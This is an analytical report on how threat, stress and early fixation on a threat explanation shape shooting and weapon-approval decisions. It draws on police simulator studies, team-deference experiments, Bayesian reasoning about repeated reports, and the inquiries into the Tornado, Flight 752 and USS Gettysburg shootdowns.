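In one study, 22 civilians and 54 police recruits did a shooting task in a brain scanner. One of two opponents appeared on a screen and, after a wait of varying length, drew either a gun or a phone. Participants had to press a button to shoot if it was a gun and do nothing if it was a phone. They received an electric shock for responding wrongly, too slowly or too soon, but only with one of the two opponents.

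Participants' hearts slowed while they waited and sped up after the opponent drew. Among the recruits, hearts slowed more when they might receive a shock. The recruits did the task on a platform that measured their sway, and they swayed less under threat. Those whose sway fell most tended to have a larger drop in heart rate.

Threat made both the police recruits and the civilians quicker to shoot armed opponents and more likely to shoot them. It also made the recruits more likely to shoot an opponent who drew a phone, but did not reliably increase this mistake among the civilians. This does not show that police training had made the recruits more prone to shoot, because the civilian group was small and the researchers did not compare the two groups directly.

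While participants waited under threat, activity increased in a region of the midbrain that controls freezing in animals, though the researchers could not rule out a contribution from neighbouring parts. In both groups, people with a larger increase tended to shoot faster on trials they got right, but the relationship was modest. The increase was not related to the speed of mistaken shots, so the results do not suggest that freezing itself causes people to shoot innocents.

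The slower heartbeat also makes stress harder to judge from outside. Someone waiting for an attack can be more alert and feel more threatened than usual even though their heart has slowed, so a low heart rate at one moment does not prove that they are calm.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in how frightening they were. The cannon raised officers' anxiety, but Cantelon's shock belt did not. *Effects of Coping-Related Traits and Psychophysiological Stress Responses* (Giessing, Frenkel and colleagues, 2019) also had a weak contrast between its conditions. Its nineteen police recruits reported more anxiety when facing an armed instructor than when facing a mannequin, but their bodies responded about equally to both and their aim did not get significantly worse. When a stressor barely changes how people feel or how their bodies respond, finding no change in their shooting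 is little evidence of how severe danger would affect it.

Time limits also differed between the studies. In Cantelon's, enemies walked towards the soldiers, who could choose when to fire. In Roy's, they appeared for two seconds, and Hashemi punished slow responses. Police officers may have less than half a second. Another work titled *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, on gaze training for police cadets, cites an experiment in which suspects took 360 milliseconds on average to raise a gun from the ground and fire. Officers who were already aiming needed 380 milliseconds to shoot back. An officer who waits to see the gun move will therefore often fire second, which makes it tempting to act on what the suspect seems about to do.

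The consequences of a mistake may matter as much as fear. The cannon fired only when the suspect had a gun, so an officer who shot someone surrendering suffered no pain. In the formula for the best criterion, this resembles raising M without changing F, which lowers c. Cantelon and Roy punished both kinds of error, which gave participants a reason to be accurate but no obvious reason to favour shooting. Participants may still have believed that shooting was safer. Cantelon and colleagues cite an earlier shock-belt experiment in which many people said they had shot at every target because they thought this made them less likely to be "shot".

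Hashemi's results show that punishing both errors does not always prevent a bias. Threat made recruits shoot the opponent with the phone more often, even though they risked a shock for doing so. One possible reason is that they also risked a shock for being slow. A person who has to fire quickly when a gun appears must prepare the movement in advance, and may then fail to stop it when a phone appears instead.

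The predictability of the shock may also matter. Cantelon and colleagues describe several experiments in which unpredictable shocks, unrelated to performance, made people better at withholding a response. Shields and colleagues also found that stress can improve the ability to hold back an action. By contrast, the studies in which threat increased wrong shots mostly tied pain to the participant's mistakes or to an opponent's attack. A general feeling of danger may therefore make people cautious, while a specific threat they think they can stop by shooting may make them more ready to fire.

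Experience seems to protect some people from the effects of threat. In a study that Li and Cui review, ordinary police officers' average anxiety rating rose from 3.07 to 4.65 when opponents fired back. The average for arrest team members rose only from 1.88 to 1.99, and their accuracy stayed at about 81%. The teams may have recruited people who were already calm, so training and experience may not explain all of the difference.

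Many police experiments measure aim as well as judgement. *Factors Influencing Marksmanship in Police Officers* (Simas, Schram and colleagues, 2022) cites New York figures in which about 30% of police shots hit their target when nobody fired back and 18% did in gunfights. These figures measure how well officers carried out a decision to shoot, and aim matters little when a supervisor approves a missile that guides itself. The figures also include no cases in which an officer correctly held fire.

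### What accurate shooters look at

The most useful place to look in a shoot/don't-shoot task is usually the suspect's hands. Li and Cui describe an experiment by Vickers and Lewinski that compared 11 elite officers with 13 novices. Over the last six glances before firing, the share of elite officers' looks directed at the object in the suspect's hand rose from 18% early on to 71% by the end, and reached 86% on successful trials. The elite officers' final steady look lasted 318 milliseconds on average, compared with 265 for novices.

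Novices looked away towards their own weapon late in the encounter on 84% of trials. When the suspect was holding a phone, novices shot 61.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for elite officers. Looking away may explain some of these mistakes, but the elite officers were also older and more experienced, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of gaze.

A German comparison found a similar pattern. Officers from tactical units looked at suspects' hands and hips for about 17.7 seconds and at their faces for 2.6 seconds. Two groups of patrol officers looked at the hands and hips for 12.5 and 9.9 seconds and at the faces for about eight seconds. The difference was especially large when the suspect's hands were in their pockets. A face attracts attention but gives little indication of whether someone has a gun, so officers have to keep watching the hands and hips even though there may be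 nothing to see there yet.

Arousal does not seem to determine how well people search. Researchers put 44 officers in a simulation of an armed attack that raised average heart rate from about 86 to 181 beats a minute. One group searched with fewer, larger eye movements, and the other made about twice as many. Their heart rates rose by similar amounts, but the first group returned fire 85.5% of the time and the second 50%. A larger share of the first group had tactical training (72% against 53%), but the two groups had similar lengths of service.

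In other experiments, threat changed how officers used their eyes. When their opponent shot back, seven officers blinked about three times as often and had their eyes closed for 2.63% of the task instead of 0.65%. They were also more likely to turn their backs while reloading. But Nieuwenhuys and colleagues found no significant change in how soon officers looked at a suspect, or in how long they looked at those who surrendered, despite the increase in wrong shots. The researchers concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected than on what they saw.

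The null result should be read with some caution because only 20 of the 36 officers wore eye trackers, and the suspects appeared so suddenly that officers had little time to search. People can also look at something without noticing it, as the studies of inattentional blindness showed. Still, the early wrong shots are difficult to explain by poor gaze alone, because looking at the hands can't help an officer who fires before the hands provide any evidence.

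### From a trigger to a button at a distance

Unlike these participants, a supervisor at a console may be judging a radar symbol instead of a person. A colleague or a machine has already proposed the attack, and the supervisor may be able to wait, issue a warning or ask for another look. The supervisor also encounters threats less often than participants did in most of the experiments. In Roy's simulation, an enemy appeared on half the trials. If people learn in training that half of all alarms are real and then apply the same criterion where most contacts are airliners, they will shoot at far too many harmless contacts.

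Unequal penalties for the two kinds of mistake will probably affect supervisors in much the same way as police officers. The cannon created this imbalance through pain, but an organisation can create a similar one by punishing people who fail to stop an attack more severely than those who kill the wrong people. Real consequences can also push people towards restraint. The study of police cadets cites evidence that Norwegian officers in real confrontations tended to hold fire until a threat to life had turned into an actual attack.

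Expectations can also change shooting decisions when nobody is in physical danger. In early computer versions of the task, members of the public required less evidence to shoot a Black target than a White one. The direction of this bias can vary, as it did in an experiment with 106 people that Li and Cui describe. Participants were slower and less accurate at sparing unarmed Black targets during practice, but wrongly shot more unarmed White targets in the main trials, perhaps because they were overcorrecting. A label such as "unknown assumed enemy" could also affect a remote supervisor who faces no threat, though these experiments do not show how strongly.

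The findings on urgency apply less fully to supervisors who approve weapon use. The police officers' wrong shots came about 380 milliseconds after the suspect appeared, before they could have properly checked for a gun. A supervisor with one minute to decide has time to see the evidence, so a mistake must involve more than a reflex. The officers' situation is closer to that of a targeting cell that allows only a few seconds for each target nomination, or a ship where a missile appears at very short range.

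Personal danger may be the largest difference between participants in the main threat experiments and a remote supervisor. The participants could be hurt themselves, as a ship's crew could. The supervisor may fear for troops on the ground, whose presence makes a miss more harmful, but the experiments did not test whether fear for other people affects readiness to shoot in the same way as fear of being hit.

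The effect of threat may also depend on whether officers physically respond. In *Effects of threat on police officers’ shooting behavior* (2012), a suspect approached officers with either a plastic knife or one that could give an electric shock. Officers fired sooner at the suspect with the electric knife, but the type of knife made no difference to their timing when they only said aloud at what point they would shoot. They judged the distance to the suspect equally well with both knives, so threat seems to have changed when they acted but not how they perceived distance.

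This could mean that a supervisor who gives a spoken approval is less prone to haste than a person holding a gun, or that officers had less reason to hurry when speaking would not stop the attacker. Using a button does not clearly prevent mistakes either, because Hashemi's recruits pressed one and still shot more unarmed opponents under threat. In both experiments the danger was to the participant, so neither shows how someone would respond from a safe headquarters.

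The stress measurements from drone crews cannot show whether the crews required less evidence before approving an attack, because they measure only arousal. To test this in air-defence or drone crews, researchers would have to count correct and mistaken approvals on targets whose identity the researchers knew, and vary the danger separately from the deadline.

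## Settling too early on a threat explanation

A supervisor with a minute to decide will usually hear several more reports after the first warning that an aircraft may be hostile. Those reports should correct a mistaken first impression, but they may not if the supervisor, or someone passing them on, has already settled on an explanation.

### Seizing and freezing

Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, trace early commitment to need for closure, which is the wish for a definite answer rather than continued uncertainty. The need is nonspecific, so any definite answer will satisfy it. A crew with a high need for closure mainly wants to settle what an aircraft is, unlike a crew that hopes for a particular answer, such as that the aircraft is civilian.

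According to the theory, this need makes people "seize" on early information to reach an answer as soon as possible, then "freeze" on that answer and resist changing their minds. It can therefore make someone easy to persuade before they have reached a view and hard to persuade afterward. A supervisor who has just noticed a contact might accept the first label a colleague suggests, then reject a correction from the same colleague half a minute later.

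People differ in how strongly they usually feel the need for cognitive closure. Webster and Kruglanski developed a questionnaire to measure this in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (1994). It covers desire for predictability, preference for order, discomfort with ambiguity, decisiveness and closed-mindedness. Armed forces value some of these traits, especially decisiveness, so a high score does not make someone a bad officer.

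Circumstances such as deadlines and noise can also raise the need for closure, according to Kruglanski and Webster, who drew partly on their own earlier experiments. In experiments from 1991, group members judged a dissenter more harshly when the dissenter spoke close to the group's deadline or when the room was noisy. In a 1993 study with Adena Klem, people discussed a legal case with a partner who disagreed with them. Noise made people who had already formed a view harder to persuade and those with little information easier to persuade.

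The reversal supports the theory, because if noise had only drowned out the partner's arguments, it should have made everyone harder to persuade. But it doesn't prove that a wish for closure was responsible, since noise also makes thinking harder, and a distracted person might settle on whichever view came to mind most easily, whether their own or their partner's. The deadline and noise results support each other, though they come from the same group of researchers, and the participants were in no danger. The military experiments on early commitment tested related ideas, such as the order of information and the influence of rank, so applying need for closure to air defence remains an inference.

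### How a first label shapes later evidence

Once a crew labels an aircraft hostile, it has to warn the aircraft, choose a weapon and watch the range. These tasks take time but do little to test whether the label is right. A better test is to look for something an attacker would probably do and an airliner would not. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) gives the example of a ship changing course to see whether an approaching aircraft turns to keep heading for it. In the study's ten pilot sessions with naval teams in a simulated Aegis combat information centre, only one team tried this. A few teams pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft, but mostly to prepare to fire rather than to make the aircraft's pilot reveal his intentions.

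The label also affects how people interpret ambiguous readings. Suppose that a fighter and an airliner are equally likely to produce a certain reading. The reading should leave an observer's estimate unchanged, but an observer might count it as favouring their preferred explanation by 1.5 to 1. With that bias, four such readings will move someone who starts out 60% sure of a threat to 88%, and someone who starts at 40% to 12%, even though the readings gave neither of them any evidence about which aircraft it was.

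People then pass on the label without their doubt about it. An operator who thinks "possibly an F-14" may say "F-14", and listeners look at their own screens expecting a fighter. People can also attach reports to the wrong aircraft. Hutchins and Kowalski found that team members in one scenario repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number instead of a hostile one's when passing information and issuing orders. Dotterway proposed that a similar mix-up happened on the Vincennes. After such a swap, people treat an accurate reading of one aircraft as evidence about the other.

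### Several reports from one mistake

Agreement among colleagues is strong evidence only if they have looked separately. Suppose that 10% of contacts are hostile, and that an operator who checks a contact independently says "threat" for 80% of the hostile ones and 20% of the harmless ones. Under Bayes' rule, each independent report of a threat multiplies the odds that the contact is hostile by 80/20, or 4. One report raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. Four independent reports raise them to 256:9, or 97%.

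If three of the four operators merely repeat what the first one said, the probability is still 31%. A real team may fall somewhere between these cases. Let r be the probability that a later operator repeats the first report without checking. When all four say "threat", the supervisor should multiply the odds by

4 × [(r + 0.8(1 − r)) / (r + 0.2(1 − r))]³.

| Chance that a later operator only repeats, r | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a threat |
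|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 40% |
| 1 | 4 | 31% |

A supervisor who wants to be 80% sure before firing should fire only in the first of these four cases. But the supervisor hears the same four voices in every case and may have no way of knowing r.

In such a team, disagreement is much stronger evidence than agreement, because an operator who only repeats the label never disagrees with it. When r is 0.8, each additional "threat" report multiplies the odds of a threat by only 1.14, while one "not a threat" report divides them by 4. It would take more than ten "threat" reports to cancel out that one doubt, assuming the doubter is as accurate as any other operator who checks. The officer on the Vincennes who suggested a commercial aircraft may have seemed outnumbered, but everyone who disagreed with him had heard the same F-14 label.

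Reports from two operators are not independent if both operators read the same faulty identification signal. Even if they look separately and carefully, both reports will contain the signal's error.

### Experiments with analysts and air-defence crews

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, tested whether military experts correct their first judgement. They gave pairs of Army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario and asked which route the enemy would probably take and how confident they were. The analysts then received three intelligence updates in which some items supported their choice and some contradicted it. Their confidence tended to rise whichever route they had chosen, and they overwhelmingly treated the new information as confirming what they already believed.

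Whether this was a mistake depends partly on how many routes were plausible. If there were only two, evidence for one was evidence against the other, so the same updates could not justify greater confidence in both. If there were three, reports that ruled out the third could reasonably make supporters of the other two more confident. Still, the updates were designed to mix supporting and contradicting items, so they should have lowered some people's confidence. Confidence generally rose instead, which suggests that analysts discounted the items that did not fit their view.

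The analysts were not under attack, so this bias can occur without acute stress. In follow-up experiments, Tolcott and his colleagues reduced the bias with a short briefing about biases and with displays that showed how uncertain the enemy's position was. Analysts also paid more attention to contradictory evidence when they could choose what to ask about than when they only received information. An officer listening to a crowded voice circuit mostly receives information and has little time to ask for more.

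Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, gave Patriot air-defence officers the same information in different orders, using the simulators at Fort Bliss in Texas. Under certain conditions, the order changed how the officers identified aircraft and their decisions about engaging them. In principle, order shouldn't matter, at least when the pieces of evidence are independent, because each piece multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by a fixed amount, and the result is the same in any order.

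In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, a talk about this research, Adelman attributes the effect to experienced personnel reinterpreting information in light of what came before it. For example, an officer might see a turn towards a defended base as a course correction if the aircraft has already identified itself as friendly, but as the start of an attack if it has not. The effect appeared in two-person teams as well as in individuals, so adding a second person did not reliably remove it.

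These results show that the order of information can change an engagement decision, but they are not direct evidence of freezing. If people freeze on an early explanation, the earliest information should have the most influence. *Human Factors Influencing Decision Making* (Jacobs and Gaver, 1998) also describes the opposite bias, in which people give too much weight to the latest information. An officer who overreacts to the latest report needs a different remedy from one who ignores it.

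The US Navy's main work on the problem was the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme, which began after the attack on the Stark and the loss of Flight 655. In the pilot sessions that Hutchins and Kowalski ran as part of the programme, each team faced three Persian Gulf scenarios in which aircraft or ships of uncertain origin approached and did not respond to warnings. Expert observers noted 148 errors. In 33 cases a team lost track of the overall situation, in 21 it did not act on something a team member had said, and in six it failed to verify a reported track. Some teams also let an operator keep sending warnings to an aircraft they had already identified as harmless.

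Researchers in the programme observed two further errors that resemble freezing. Some captains and Tactical Action Officers kept their first threat assessment throughout a scenario regardless of new information. Some judged a track by old intelligence, or by what similar tracks had done, instead of by its own behaviour.

These findings do not show that stress caused the errors. The researchers varied workload and ambiguity but did not try to frighten anyone, and the tally does not compare hard scenarios with easy ones. The scenarios also had no correct ending. In most of them the aircraft flew away, as often happens at sea, so the researchers could not count how many first assessments were wrong.

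Experience may not protect officers much against an early suggestion. In another experiment, officers trained in air warfare saw a map, detailed data about one aircraft and a set of possible responses. They tended to order responses that matched those they had been shown, and this influence was as strong for highly experienced officers as for less experienced ones.

### Rank and silence in a stressed team

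A team can catch a mistaken label if someone doubts it, says so and the others listen. Many writers on organisations expected stress to make this less likely by concentrating authority at the top, with subordinates deferring more and leaders listening less.

*Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991) tested this idea with 78 men at a US Navy technical school. Each man saw a recording of his supposed partner, who was either a higher-ranking lieutenant or a lower-ranking seaman. For each of 25 pairs of checkerboard patterns, the man chose the one with more white, saw the partner's choice, and gave a final answer. The researchers picked patterns with no clear right answer and had the partner disagree most of the time.

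To create stress, the researchers told half the men that they would do the task during a tear-gas drill and that only their own final score would count for the team. No gas was released. The table shows how often the men kept their own answer when the partner disagreed.

| Partner | Without stress | Under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant (higher rank) | 57% | 41% |
| Seaman (lower rank) | 73% | 60% |

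Men of lower rank than their partner deferred more under stress, as expected. Men of higher rank also deferred more, by about the same amount, which contradicts the prediction that leaders stop listening. Driskell and Salas concluded that stress makes everyone more receptive to other people's judgements. Their experiment combined threat with higher stakes, so it can't show which was responsible. Deferring is also reasonable on a task with no clear answer, whereas an officer with accurate altitude data has better grounds to resist.

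A captain who listens more closely to subordinates benefits when one of them has noticed a civil transponder code, but is also more likely to accept a false report that an aircraft is diving. The captain of the Vincennes accepted such a report from his team.

The men in the experiment also saw each other's supposed choices automatically, so nobody had to speak up, which is the hardest part of dissent. Evidence from aviation suggests that subordinates often stay silent. Driskell and Salas cite observations that junior aircrew hesitate to question the captain in an emergency, and that some have withheld information the captain needed. They also describe a study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach of a simulated flight. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over. This result shows how strong deference can be, but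 not how much stress adds to it, without a comparison group of crews under less pressure.

Stress may also make people concentrate on their own job and lose sight of the team's. Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999), in *Does Stress Lead To A Loss Of Team Perspective?*, extended the idea of attentional narrowing from displays to colleagues. In their experiment, stress shifted people's focus from the team towards themselves, and teams whose members kept a broader perspective performed better. Adjusting statistically for this shift made the effect of stress on performance much weaker. This is consistent with stress harming teams partly by turning members' attention inward, although the adjustment cannot rule out other causes.

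An operator in this state might read the altitude correctly and never consider whether the captain has heard it. In a doctoral dissertation, Ellis (2003) found that stress also made teams worse at coordinating how they retrieved information from one another. The size of the effect depended on what information the members had shared beforehand. Stress harmed how teams allocated information, but less so when the whole team received critical feedback instead of one member.

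On a shared voice circuit, people who agree with a label such as "F-14" can repeat it in a one-second gap. Someone who doubts it needs a longer pause to explain, for example, that the aircraft is climbing and sending a civil code, and the nerve to contradict a senior officer. If nobody objects, the supervisor cannot tell whether the others checked and agreed, did not check, or disagreed and kept quiet.

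### When early commitment is justified

Settling on an explanation quickly is sometimes reasonable, because a crew that keeps every possibility open cannot prepare a weapon, choose a manoeuvre or divide up its work, and each second of delay reduces the chance of stopping a real attack. Someone who expects an attack may also have good reason to. If half of the contacts on an approach are hostile, a single report that is four times as likely for a hostile contact as for a non-hostile one raises the probability of a threat to 80%. If 90% are hostile, the same report raises it to 97%.

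Whether to make one more check depends on what it might prevent and what the delay would cost. Suppose a supervisor thinks a contact is a threat with probability p and is ready to fire. A further check would correctly clear a harmless contact with probability s and wrongly clear a real threat with probability m. If the check confirms a real threat, the delay means that the threat still gets through with probability δ, although firing at once would have stopped it. Using M and F again for the harm from a miss and from a wrong attack, the check is worthwhile when

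(1 − p)sF > p[m + (1 − m)δ]M.

The left side is the expected harm the check prevents, and the right side is the expected harm it adds. Suppose F is four times M, so the supervisor wants to be at least 80% sure before firing, and s is 0.8 and m is 0.2. If p is 0.9, the check is worthwhile as long as δ is below about 19%. If p is 0.99, the check is not worthwhile even when δ is zero, because the supervisor would still be 96% sure of a threat after a result that suggested there was none.

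The weak point of this calculation is p. For the supervisor who hears four reports that all come from one label, the real probability of a threat is 31%, but a supervisor who treats the reports as independent will put it at 97%. Even a reassuring check would then lower the estimate only to 88%, so looking again seems pointless. A person who has settled on the wrong explanation can therefore seem to have a good reason not to check it.

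Committing early to a threat explanation is justified when the evidence supports it after the supervisor has discounted repeated reports of the same information, and when no check that fits into the remaining time could change the decision. It is premature when such a check is available and worth the delay, but nobody makes it because the matter seems settled. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the commitment was premature, because a crew can be right by luck or wrong despite being careful.

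A crew can also treat an aircraft as hostile, ready a missile and send warnings without committing to fire, provided that somebody is still looking for evidence that the aircraft is not hostile. Looking for such evidence need not make officers hesitant. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* (Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, 1996) reports that training Army officers to question their own assessments did not lower their confidence in them.

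## Later mistaken shootdowns compared

If stress and a fixed expectation explain the loss of Flight 655, they should also appear in other mistaken shootdowns by air-defence crews. Official inquiries have examined several such cases since 2003. In each, the crew had reason to expect an attack, but the inquiries mostly blamed faulty identification, broken communications and poor preparation. One inquiry concluded that there had been enough time to prevent the mistake.

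### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) contains the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar showed a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. They used IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment to check for a friendly transponder and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The board found that they had followed the rules of engagement.

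Patriot's computer gave the false warning because its criteria for identifying hostile missiles, based on flight profile and other characteristics, were very broad. They had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent towards its base. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower, to match the weapons Iraq was known to have. In signal detection terms, the software had a low decision criterion.

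The crew's own check for an IFF reply also provided less new evidence than it seemed to, because a missing reply was one of the characteristics the computer used to classify a track. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave its crew no warning. The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted kind of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq.

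Nobody outside the battery was well placed to object, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew also lacked information about the wider airspace as a result. The board thought this information would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

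Time pressure contributed through both the crew's training and the short decision window. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The summary does not mention stress. The crew may still have been stressed, but a calm crew with the same training, seeing the same symbol and receiving no reply, could easily have fired too. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

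The Patriot crew did not clearly over-rely on their system. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes people who favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it, and the crew had almost no contradicting information.

On 2 April 2003, eleven days after the Tornado was lost, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The operators had again mistaken an aircraft for an incoming missile, this time a ballistic one. Two such errors so close together are easier to explain by a weakness in the system or its procedures than by unrelated lapses under stress. But the crews also shared a fear of missile attack, so the repetition does not rule out stress. The table below omits the F/A-18 because the comparison depends on detailed accounts of what each crew saw and heard.

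### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The United States had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. World of Aviation reports that Iran raised its air-defence alert level at about four on the morning of the shootdown.

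Iran's Civil Aviation Organisation traced the mistake to a unit whose radar was misaligned. According to FlightGlobal, the error arose when the unit changed position at 04:54. The radar's north reference was off by 105 degrees.

An error of this kind is hard to notice because it rotates the whole picture around the launcher by the same angle. Each aircraft appears at the wrong bearing, but its range and approach speed are correct, and so are the distances between aircraft. To find the error, an operator has to compare the picture with something outside it, such as a known airway or another unit's radar. With such an error, an airliner leaving Tehran's main airport could look like a target approaching the capital from the south-west.

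The misalignment does not fully explain the attack. Four other flights left the same airport between 05:00 and 05:39, after the unit had moved, and were not shot down, although the display would have shown their directions incorrectly too. According to FlightGlobal, it is unclear why the unit singled out Flight 752.

WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) recounts that the operator reported the target, got no answer from his command and fired anyway. He then fired a second missile, although the first had probably hit. According to the Iranian report, as quoted by OPSGROUP, an operator who could not reach the Coordination Centre and had received no order to fire was not authorised to fire. Iran's procedure thus gave someone else the chance to refuse, and no answer counted as a refusal, but the operator acted as if it left the decision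 to him.

Iran's explanation focuses on this one man. Its final report, as quoted in AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure*, gives the cause of the crash as the launching of two missiles, which doesn't explain the decision to launch them. But military experts told a Canadian government team that the unit's immediate command would have been responsible for overseeing the operator, according to *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*. The team's *Command and Control Failures* adds that Iran provided no substantive information about what its military had done to reduce the known risk of misidentification.

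The Canadian team also suggested that pressure might have contributed in two ways. The unit's immediate command may have been too busy to process messages as they arrived, although a lack of communications capacity would explain the missing answer equally well. The operator may also have become fixated on targets in his assigned sector and overlooked signs that this one was an airliner, which would be a case of attentional narrowing. Both suggestions are inferences from the sequence of events, and Iran's own explanation does not rely on either.

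### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two aviators had ejected, and both aviators survived. The second missile missed by about 100 feet. The Navy published its findings a year later, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarizes them. The Navy redacted much of the full report, which journalists have quoted at length.

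The cruiser's crew had good reason to expect missiles. Houthi forces had tried to attack US Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023. That night the strike group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

#### How the fighters became missiles

Much of what went wrong happened before anyone had to decide whether to fire. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A ten-day exercise to practise working together was cut to two days because no refuelling ship was available. The cruiser took no part in planning the attack on Yemen, and members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would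 leave and return.

The equipment that should have filled this gap was unreliable. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours earlier that evening. The ship's IFF was malfunctioning. While the aircraft were returning, the combat information center crew was changing shifts, and a helicopter landing forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the fighters appeared as "unknown". The team mistook them for cruise missiles.

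The watch team did not know that the IFF had failed, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains, and this matters more than the fault itself. Let b be the probability that the equipment is broken. Suppose that working equipment fails to get a reply from 2% of friendly aircraft, and that a missile never replies. Silence then multiplies the odds that a contact is a missile by

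1/[b + 0.02(1 − b)].

In an invented example, a crew who are initially 20% sure that a contact is a missile, and who trust their equipment completely, should be 93% sure after hearing nothing. If they know there is an even chance that the equipment is broken, they should be only 33% sure. If they know it is broken, silence is not evidence either way, and they should stay at 20%. A calm crew reasoning correctly could therefore become nearly certain of a threat because nobody had told them about a fault.

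Accounts of the inquiry differ on how much the equipment mattered. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but it also lists the faulty IFF among the reasons the fighters appeared as unknown. TWZ quotes passages from the report that include the deficient IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of the decision. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem was not limited to this cruiser, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system since the incident.

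#### Time to object

On the day of the shootdown, Fortune (2024) noted that Houthi fire had sometimes left sailors just seconds to decide. But the investigation found that in this case watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The captain presumably had much less time, but others in the group could have corrected the tactical picture before the captain had to decide.

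Some people noticed the mistake after the firing started. The strike group's lawyer saw friendly symbols on what others had called a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. The battle watch captain, who could have passed on an order to stop, did not do so for almost five minutes.

Both missiles left the ship within about a minute, so a cease-fire order after two minutes would have been too late to prevent either launch. The investigation still concluded that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. If a team has just one minute to stop a mistaken engagement, the right to intervene helps only when the person watching already doubts that the target is hostile.

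The inquiry mainly blamed the cruiser's captain, calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), investigators faulted crew members at several levels for missing warning signs, not voicing concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology. The charge of over-reliance fits better here than in the Tornado case, because the crew could have requested correct information from elsewhere in the strike group.

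Earlier that night, the captain was surprised to learn that commanders had switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the group against drones and missiles, and he called his superiors to raise a concern. So he was willing to question an order, but after the call his team still had no accurate list of which aircraft remained in the air.

### What recurs, and how far stress explains it

| | Tornado, 2003 | Flight 752, 2020 | USS Gettysburg, 2024 |
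|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | About one minute | Long enough to report the target, but the operator fired without an answer | Enough for the strike group to prevent the mistake |
| Threat expected | Iraqi ballistic missiles | American attack | More Houthi drones and cruise missiles |
| What the system showed | An anti-radiation missile heading for the battery, with no IFF reply | A target on a bearing 105 degrees from the true one | "Unknown" contacts, with IFF malfunctioning |
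| Who could have objected | Battalion headquarters, through a radio relay | The Coordination Centre and the unit's immediate command | The watch team, strike group staff and the admiral |
| What the inquiry blamed | Classification criteria, rules, training, IFF, communications and flight routes | The operator, misalignment and failed communication | Mainly the captain, also silent crew members, poor joint training and faulty equipment |
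| Evidence of stress | None mentioned | Inferred by outside experts | Official, but tentative |

None of these inquiries reports measurements of acute stress. The Gettysburg report comes closest, stating that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the watch team's understanding of events. That phrase could cover acute stress, fatigue or both. Business Insider, which reviewed the report before its release, says that crew fatigue may have played a role. TWZ's remark that the early Houthi attack put additional stress on the crews is the reporter's own. The Vincennes inquiry is unusual because it asked medical specialists for a diagnosis.

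Expectation of attack is much better documented than stress. All three crews were on guard against a particular enemy, and each saw a contact that seemed to match. But scenario fulfilment, Fogarty's explanation for the Vincennes, requires people to distort accurate data, which these crews mostly didn't have. The Patriot computer misidentified its target, and the Iranian unit showed the airliner in the wrong direction. On the Gettysburg, much of the information that would have identified the fighters never reached the people who needed it. Closer attention to the display would have done little to help the Patriot crew and might have made the Iranian operator more confident in a false picture.

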